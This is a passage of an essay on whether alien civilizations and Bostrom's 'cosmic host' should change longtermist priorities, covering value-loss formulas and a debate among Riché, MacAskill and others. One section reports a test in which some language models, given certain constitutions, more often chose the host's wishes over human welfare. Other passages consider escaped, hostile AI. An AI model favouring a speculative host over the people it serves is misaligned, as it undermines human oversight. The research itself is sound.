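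Bostrom allows for this possibility. He says that timing could have an important effect on a superintelligence's character, but that this effect is very unclear. He also says the host might want humans to solve the problem of controlling an AI's goals first. His view about delays applies only when other things are equal, and they rarely would be.

### Guessing what the norms are

We don't know what the cosmic norms are, but Bostrom guesses that we should avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, support cooperation that benefits everyone, and be modest and willing to learn. He also suggests that we should secure resources and later place them under the control of those norms. He thinks the norms might be summarized simply, with a phrase such as "Loving kindness".

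These guesses conflict when we apply them to the galaxy. A modest civilization might leave it for others, but one that wanted to contribute resources to the host might claim it before its resources go to waste. Someone who knew the host existed but not what it wanted could defend either choice. Doing nothing isn't a safe default, because it may let someone else take the galaxy.

*Schelling Goodness and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposes a more systematic way to guess. Suppose you have to meet someone in Paris but can't contact them to agree on a place. You might go to the Eiffel Tower because you expect them to expect you there. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such *focal points*, which let people coordinate without communicating. We can similarly ask how members of many different successful civilizations would answer a moral question if they were all trying to give the same answer.

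*Schelling Goodness* argues that different civilizations would agree that stealing is bad. A society whose members had to guard everything against everyone else would waste resources and find it hard to plan. Even a single cell needs to keep its chemical processes from interfering too much with each other. This argument is short and assumes little about biology or culture, so very different minds could discover it and expect others to discover it too.

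A commenter isn't convinced that "stealing" would be an important idea everywhere. A civilization might consist of countless agents that all serve one central superintelligence. If one agent was doing badly, the superintelligence might take its resources and start another without asking permission, because asking would waste time. The author replies that the argument uses a particular definition of stealing, and asks the commenter which step is wrong.

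We could also reach the wrong answer by trusting simple arguments. Suppose that 10% of civilizations would call something good for an obvious reason, 20% would call it bad for an obvious reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to understand. We would notice only the obvious reasons and might guess "bad", even though 80% of civilizations would say "good".

*Schelling Goodness* also distinguishes recognizing a norm from following it. A civilization could know that most others would call stealing bad and still rob its neighbors. Even if every civilization refused to steal, they would still need to decide whether taking an unclaimed galaxy counts as stealing.

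### Power and moral authority

Even if we knew what the host wanted, its power wouldn't make its wishes right. Bostrom raises this objection himself, noting that if the strong have the most influence over norms, and norms determine what is moral, the weak might have no moral protection.

He replies that powerful people sometimes create norms that protect the weak. For example, one faction of an elite might promise ordinary people rights in return for their help against a rival faction. Compassionate people can also use their influence to defend others. Similar things might happen among civilizations, but this only shows that cosmic norms could be kind, and we would still have to find out whether they were.

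Bostrom also argues that moral words might keep their meaning when we talk about societies with different norms. Even if our society had developed the norm "might makes right", mistreating the powerless might not have been permissible, because "permissible" in our language refers to the norms we actually have. People in that society would mean something different by the word.

This helps with imaginary societies, but not with the real host. If "wrong" refers to human norms, the host can't change what is wrong by having different ones. If it refers to the host's actual norms, and under those norms might makes right, the powerless have no protection. The constitutive argument needs the second meaning, so it can't rule out the result described in the objection.

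*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) interprets the host as something that functions as God, so Plato's question about the gods applies to it. Is something right because the host approves of it, or does the host approve of it because it is right? If the host's approval makes things right, it could make torture right by approving of it. If the host approves of things because they are right, its approval is at best a reliable guide to morality, and we still have to ask whether its members' judgement is better than ours.

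The derivative reasons avoid this problem because they don't depend on power. In the train example, the passenger who defers is the one strong enough to shut the window. But the same reasons would also require us to respect the wishes of weak civilizations that have no influence over cosmic norms. They would therefore support being considerate to everyone, rather than deferring especially to the host, which Bostrom defines by its dominance.

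### If the host is divided

The host's members might also disagree with each other. Bostrom accepts that the host could be anything from a single unified being to a crowd of civilizations in open conflict, but he replies that enemies can still share a norm. For example, two countries at war might both wish that someone strong enough would force them to stop.

He suggests that a good cosmic citizen could help end such conflicts, as neutral countries do when they provide humanitarian aid or propose a settlement. He warns that clumsy meddling can make things worse and draw the mediator into the fight.

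A shared wish for peace doesn't settle who should have what. If half of the host wanted a galaxy full of libraries and the other half wanted it full of cities, we couldn't obey both. Our prudential reasons for obeying might cancel out too, since each half could punish us for pleasing the other. A divided host would therefore more likely agree on rules for settling disputes, such as sharing galaxies or keeping promises, than on what to build in those galaxies.

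### Testing language models

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at discovering cosmic norms, but nobody can test this yet. In early 2026, a researcher ran a much more modest test of whether language models give different advice after reading instructions that take cosmic norms seriously.

The researcher began with a 37-clause "constitution" for an AI, based on Anthropic's early principles for its Claude models. Language models playing six delegates with different ethical outlooks proposed changes to each clause. Another model combined these changes into two versions, one with a 10% chance that the cosmic host exists and the other with a 90% chance. The researcher put one version at a time in the prompts of several models and gave them 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each, the models chose between protecting human welfare,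 reducing suffering and doing what the host would want. The researcher ran most tests three times.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side 18% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for two versions of Claude Opus and 0% to 11% for two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. With the 90% constitution, Gemini's figure rose to 35%, Claude Opus 4.6's rose by only three percentage points, and GPT-5.1's fell. Claude Opus 4.5 originally favored human welfare, but the constitution mainly moved it towards reducing suffering.

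In one scenario, siding with the host meant continuing to run a machine that made trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models sided with the host when they were given no constitution, but switched after reading the 90% version because it also prioritized preventing severe suffering. A version of Qwen, a Chinese model, argued that nobody would trust a partner who accepted torture as a side effect.

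The researcher also wrote a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only general reasoning about which policies many different agents could adopt. This constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro towards the host's side by 25 percentage points, compared with 17 for the 90% constitution. This might mean the model was responding to the reasoning and not just to talk of aliens. But the new constitution also left out the priority on preventing suffering, which could explain some of the difference.

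The researcher calls the work exploratory. The test used only 30 scenarios, so Gemini's 17-point change amounts to about five scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6's three-point change to about one. Models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the tested models were reasoning about the host or imitating familiar fiction. Training a model on a constitution might also have a different effect from putting the constitution in a prompt. The answers couldn't show whether a model had found a real cosmic norm, because nobody has one to compare them with.

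## What the existence of others would change about priorities on Earth

People already make decisions that affect whether Earth's descendants will ever reach another galaxy, though nobody can yet consult other civilizations about them. If another civilization would use that galaxy anyway, humanity's survival might matter less to the distant future than it seems to, and the character of whatever spreads from Earth might matter more.

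### The loss if Earth's civilization never spreads

Suppose that Earth's descendants would use *R* units of resources. Let *E* now be the expected value they would create per unit, *A* the expected value that others would create per unit, and *f* the recovered share. If Earth's descendants spread, those resources produce *R* × *E*. If they don't, others use *f* × *R* of the resources and produce *f* × *R* × *A*. The loss is the difference between the two, and dividing it by *R* × *E* gives the fraction of value lost:

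1 − *f* × (*A*/*E*)

With Riché's estimate of 84% for *f*, the loss is 16% if *A* equals *E* and 58% if *A* is half of *E*. If *A* is 1.2 times *E*, the loss is slightly below zero, so the universe would be a little better without us. Other estimates of the recovered share give very different results:

| Recovered share | *A* is half of *E* | *A* equals *E* | *A* is 1.2 times *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
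| 1% | 99.5% | 99% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 85% | 70% | 64% |
| 64% | 68% | 36% | 23% |
| 84% | 58% | 16% | −0.8% |
| 95% | 52.5% | 5% | −14% |

If aliens would create only a hundredth as much value as humans from the same resources, at least 99% of the value is lost if humans never use those resources, even if aliens take all of them. Someone who agrees with Soares that aliens would do far worse than humans therefore has little reason to care how common aliens are.

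The formula covers only disasters after which nothing spreads from Earth. In an online debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction, the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. If machines killed everyone and then settled the galaxies, humans would be extinct, but the library builders would recover nothing. MacAskill guessed that total extinction has a 1% to 5% chance of becoming unavoidable this century.

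Multiplying separate estimates of *f* and *A* is also risky, because the civilizations that recover the most resources may use them worst. Suppose our neighbors are equally likely to be Carlsmith's locusts, who would take everything and create nothing of value, or kind aliens, who would take half and use it as well as we would. The average recovered share is 75% and the average *A* is half of *E*, so the formula gives a loss of 62.5%. But others would recover none of the value in the first case and half in the second, which averages to a quarter, so the true loss is 75%.

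### When the formula misleads

A percentage loss makes sense only if *E* is well above zero. If *E* is 0.01, *A* is 1 and *f* is 84%, the formula gives a loss of −8,300%. Raising *E* by only 0.01, to 0.02, halves this to −4,100%.

If *E* is negative, the formula can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose both civilizations would fill their galaxies with misery, so that *E* and *A* are both −1. The formula again gives a loss of 16%. But if Earth's descendants stayed home, the total would rise from −1 to −0.84, because 16% of the resources would stay unused and nobody would suffer there. The plain difference *E* − *f* × *A* is safer to use. It is −0.16 here, and −0.83 when *E* is 0.01 and *A* is 1.

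*E* could plausibly be near or below zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, modeled a future in which people spread through space along with farmed and wild animals. The result was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. A creature with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, enough for the suffering of wild animals to outweigh human happiness.

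They still conclude that *E* is probably positive. Future agents will have powerful tools for getting what they want, and they will probably want things we consider good or neutral. It would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what we consider bad. This argument doesn't depend on anything specifically human, so it also gives us some reason to expect *A* to be positive. It is less reassuring about suffering that nobody wants but people cause as a side effect, as on factory farms.

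### Existence neutrality

Riché's *existence neutrality hypothesis* is that changing humanity's chance of producing a space-faring civilization creates little value compared with improving the civilization humanity would produce. It combines Riché's civilization-saturation and civilization-similarity hypotheses, so it holds only if *f* × (*A*/*E*) is close to 1.

Riché guesses that other civilizations would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit as ours, but uses 90% to be cautious. Multiplying this by an *f* of 84% gives about 75%, so total extinction would lose only a quarter of the value. However, Riché's 80% confidence interval for *A*/*E* runs from 0.25 to 2. With the same *f*, extinction would lose 79% of the value at the lower end of that range and gain 68% at the upper end. The claim that survival barely matters therefore holds only on average, and learning more about *A*/*E* could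 easily change what we should do.

If the 75% is right, preventing nuclear wars and engineered plagues loses three quarters of its importance for the distant future, and influencing what kind of civilization spreads becomes relatively more important. A simple version of Riché's own model shows how priorities would change. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Earth produces a good civilization, worth 1, and a 25% chance that it produces machines that spread and create nothing of value. In the remaining 25% of cases nothing spreads, and others recover 75% of the average value of what would have spread. Two thirds of the civilizations that spread are good, so others recover 0.5. This is how much value we gain, on average, for each unit of probability we shift:

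| What we make more likely | Nobody else is there | Others recover 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Something spreads instead of nothing | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Nothing spreads instead of worthless machines | 0 | 0.5 |
| A good civilization spreads instead of worthless machines | 1 | 1 |

In an empty universe, it makes no difference whether worthless machines take the galaxies or nobody does. If others would use the galaxies, stopping such machines becomes three times as valuable as preventing extinction. This comparison assumes that the two are equally easy, but people know much more about preventing pandemics than about restraining machines that have escaped their control.

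A hostile civilization could also damage resources that would never have been ours. Michael St Jules, another participant in the debate, pointed out that our descendants might replace aliens, help them or harm them. Suppose the library builders create 1 unit of value per unit of resources, and machines from Earth spoil one unit of the builders' own resources for every unit they take of ours. For each unit taken, the machines would destroy 0.84 units of value by keeping the builders out and another 1 unit by attacking them, compared with total extinction.

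*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests giving early AI systems a desire not to settle space, which developers could remove once they were sure the systems would accept correction. But the systems that most need this desire are those whose training has gone wrong, and the same failure might have affected the desire too. Riché thinks developers might still succeed if they have some control over what a system values.

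### Catastrophe, extinction and gambling

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made a related argument in 2022. It starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would destroy humanity's whole future. Tabarrok replied that if intelligent aliens live nearby, they will fill the galaxy whether or not we survive, so the first 99% of deaths would matter more than the last 1%.

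Aliens would narrow the gap between catastrophe and extinction, but they would reverse Parfit's ranking only if they recovered almost all the value lost through our extinction. MacAskill estimates that Earth's descendants could affect about 10²² stars. If our descendants would have settled all of them and aliens recovered 84% of the value, the loss would still be equivalent to more than 10²¹ settled stars. Even if aliens left us only our solar system, it could support far more people over the next few billion years than the roughly eight billion alive today.

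Tabarrok's argument works better as a claim about risk. Bostrom has recommended maximizing the chance of an "okay" outcome, one that avoids existential disaster. Tabarrok thinks that if there are aliens, we should be more willing to gamble and maximize expected value instead. Suppose a cautious policy guarantees a future worth 50, while a bold one has a 45% chance of a future worth 100 and a 55% chance of extinction. Without aliens, the bold policy has an expected value of 45, so the cautious one is better. If aliens would recover 84% of the resources and use them as well as the cautious policy would, extinction leaves a future worth 42, and the bold policy's expected value rises to about 68, more than the cautious policy's 50.

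This reasoning applies only to gambles that leave the galaxies free for others if they fail. Tabarrok names AI and biotechnology as gambles that would look better if others exist. An engineered plague might leave the galaxies free, but a hostile AI might take them for itself. The bold policy would then be worth 45 again, or less if the AI attacked the aliens too. The calculation also counts only distant galaxies. People facing a 55% chance of losing their lives could reasonably object that nobody is entitled to take that risk for them, even if the library builders would benefit.

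### Whether we can do better than the average civilization

In the debate on Tremlett's page, Tyler John, a philosopher and AI researcher, found it implausible that others would do about as well as we would. He has at least some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do, so he can steer the human future towards what he judges best. He also thinks the best futures are vastly better than middling ones, because a few ways of using resources may be worth many times more than all the rest.

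Riché answered that the claim is about averages, not about what our efforts can change, and that we know too little to say whether human ancestry raises or lowers the average.

John has good reason to improve the future he can influence, but this doesn't make *E* greater than *A*. Other civilizations presumably have members who try to improve their futures too, and *A* already includes the results. To show that our future is likely to be better than theirs, he would need evidence that our efforts are unusually good. If our efforts raised *E* to 30% above *A*, the loss from extinction would rise from 16% to about 35%.

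His point about the best futures is more damaging to Riché's position. Suppose that an ordinary future is worth 1 and the best kind is worth 10,000, and that one civilization in a thousand achieves the best kind. The average civilization is then worth about 11. If humanity's chance were two in a thousand, *E* would be about 21, and the loss from extinction would rise from 16% to 56%. Riché can correctly reply that we have no evidence of such an advantage, but if value is distributed this unevenly, an advantage too small to notice would make the claim of similarity badly wrong.

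John also asked whether releasing a badly designed AI would be much the same as letting another civilization take over. Riché replied that it wouldn't, because an unknown alien civilization has some chance of controlling its machines and giving them good values, whereas we are assuming that this AI has already gone wrong. The reply is convincing, and it explains how someone who isn't troubled by extinction can still be alarmed about what might replace us.

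MacAskill had a different objection. He was sympathetic to the idea that Earth is a typical case, which he said had long been one of his reasons for giving more weight to improving the future than to preventing total extinction. But suppose that Earth's civilization is worth *V*, and that if everyone worked on it, they could raise this to *V*+ or lower it to *V*−. If we assume that aliens are like us, we could assign them any of these three values, and choosing *V* seems arbitrary. MacAskill thought we should instead ask how our prospects compare with those of a random civilization, and that we could reasonably conclude they are quite a bit better or worse.

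Riché replied that the choice hardly matters if *V*+ and *V*− differ from *V* by less than 1%. The difference might become large only once people were much surer of the effects of their actions, for example if they were choosing the values of the first superintelligence.

This reply preserves the claim of similarity but weakens the advice that Riché draws from it. If there is a 5% chance of total extinction, which would lose 16% of the value, eliminating the risk would save 0.8% of the value in expectation. If nobody can improve the future by more than 1%, improving it is hardly a better cause than preventing extinction. The advice makes sense mainly for people who can influence an unusually decisive choice, an exception Riché already makes. But MacAskill's objection applies again in those cases, because the choice could make our civilization very different from the average one.

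Neither side has shown how *A* compares with *E*. Riché has shown that we need evidence before assuming humans would do better, and MacAskill has shown that we can't treat Earth as typical while also expecting to change its prospects greatly.

MacAskill thinks that other civilizations reduce the importance of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agrees for now. The factor would be larger if a new civilization would soon evolve on Earth after us. In 2023 MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably give such a civilization a 90% chance of evolving and aliens a 90% chance of settling our region. If the two were independent, the chance that nobody would replace us would be 1%. Toby Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

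A factor of ten would not make a hugely important cause unimportant, but it could reverse the order of two causes of similar importance. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) already treats survival as only part of the problem. If we accept MacAskill's upper estimate that humanity's future will achieve a tenth of its possible value, and extinction would lose 16% of that tenth, then even certain extinction would lose only 1.6% of what is possible, while improving the future could gain up to 90%.

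Improvements are useful only if they last. In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen noted that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thinks lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, because advanced AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely or whoever holds a star system may be able to defend it forever. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely.

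### Keeping options open

People who don't know whether *A* is greater than *E* could secure resources without deciding how to use them, and reflect before doing anything they can't undo. If they concluded that the library builders should have the galaxy, they could still hand it over. Riché similarly raises the possibility of giving a superintelligence the goal of working out which goals to pursue, an idea known as the *long reflection*.

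Suppose we could fill a galaxy with cities now, and there is a 60% chance that this is the best use. The best use is worth 1 and any other use is worth 0.1, so acting now has an expected value of 0.64. If we reflected first and were sure to find the best use, we would get 1 if we still controlled the galaxy afterwards. If others might seize it meanwhile and use it in a way worth 0.1, reflection would be better as long as the risk of losing control was below 40%. If reflection found the best use only 80% of the time, that risk would have to be below 25%.

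Waiting looks much worse if the people who seize the galaxy would do active harm. If reflection always succeeds but their use of the galaxy would be worth −1, waiting is better only if the risk of a seizure is below 18%. A policy of waiting that binds only volunteers leaves the decision to people who are unwilling to wait, and they are probably less scrupulous.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise a problem with one argument for preventing extinction, which is that our descendants will know more than we do and can decide not to settle space if it would be a mistake. Indifferent or malicious people control most of the bad futures we should worry about, and they wouldn't use that option. Suppose there is a 60% chance that careful people find that settling space is good, worth 1, a 10% chance that careful people find it is bad, worth −1, and a 30% chance that indifferent or malicious people go ahead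 with a bad future, also worth −1. If no one could decide against settling, the expected value would be 0.2. With the option, careful people who foresee a bad result stay home, which raises the expected value only to 0.3.

Holding a distant galaxy in reserve would not be fully neutral. To keep others out, Earth's descendants would have to get there first and be able to defend it, and their control could be permanent if defenders have the advantage. New instructions would take a billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, so the machines guarding it would have to leave with rules about whom to admit and when to give it up. Whoever wrote those rules would already have made some of the decisions that the reserve was supposed to postpone. The energy from the galaxy's stars would also be wasted in the meantime.

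Staying at home for a century to reflect avoids most of these problems and gives up almost no reachable space. It works only if everyone on Earth waits, because a single group that left early could take the best places. Some authority would have to stop such groups, and it might be tempted to keep its power afterward. John describes attempts to change the distant future as, roughly, "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, a description that also fits a reflection whose organizers choose who takes part.

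These drawbacks are a reason to keep the restrictions few and set an end date for them. A ban on permanent claims to other galaxies, for example, requires much less power than a plan for using them. Such a ban is also easier to agree on before anyone can leave, because few people would have to give up anything they now want. MacAskill observes that hardly anyone is interested in ensuring that resources outside the solar system go to their best use, so a few people could still make a difference.

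### Reasons to survive that don't depend on galaxies

Human extinction would kill everyone alive, no matter how well an alien civilization used the stars. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* accepts that near-term reasons to prevent nuclear wars and pandemics would remain.

For some people these are the main reasons. St Jules believes that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. He thinks preventing extinction is good because it saves billions of existing people, and he doesn't count the loss of their possible descendants as a further reason. He still prioritizes ensuring that any descendants we do have will live well, since they could vastly outnumber the people alive today.

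MacAskill pointed out a surprising consequence of caring only about particular individuals. Almost anything we do changes which people will be born later, so we can hardly benefit any specific future person. But our actions today don't affect which distant aliens will exist, so we could benefit specific aliens by leaving resources for them. Someone with this view might think the library builders have a stronger claim to the galaxy than our distant descendants. The claim would cover only builders who would exist anyway, not those born because they had a new galaxy to live in.

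People also want to survive. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risks. There are roughly 340 million Americans, so lowering the risk of a disaster that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives on average, worth about $3.4 trillion. MacAskill cites a more cautious figure of over $1 trillion. Tremlett doubts that we can use the $10 million figure this way, because officials designed it for much smaller decisions. But even a small fraction of either total would justify far more protection, without counting any value beyond Earth.

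Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that measures against extinction often also reduce the risk of smaller catastrophes, from which humanity would recover but perhaps with worse institutions and values. These measures also tend to promote peace and cooperation between countries, which people will need in order to develop dangerous technologies safely. Preventing a nuclear war could therefore improve *E* as well as the chance that Earth's descendants exist. Only the second benefit shrinks if others would replace us.

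Finally, value may not grow in proportion to resources. MacAskill imagines a large and happy population that never leaves the solar system and dies out with the Sun in about five billion years. A total utilitarian would consider this a negligible fraction of the value that 10²² stars could support. On a common-sense view, it would already be a great success, perhaps more than half as good as the best possible future. If so, humanity could achieve most of the value of its best possible future around one star, even if the library builders took the distant galaxies.
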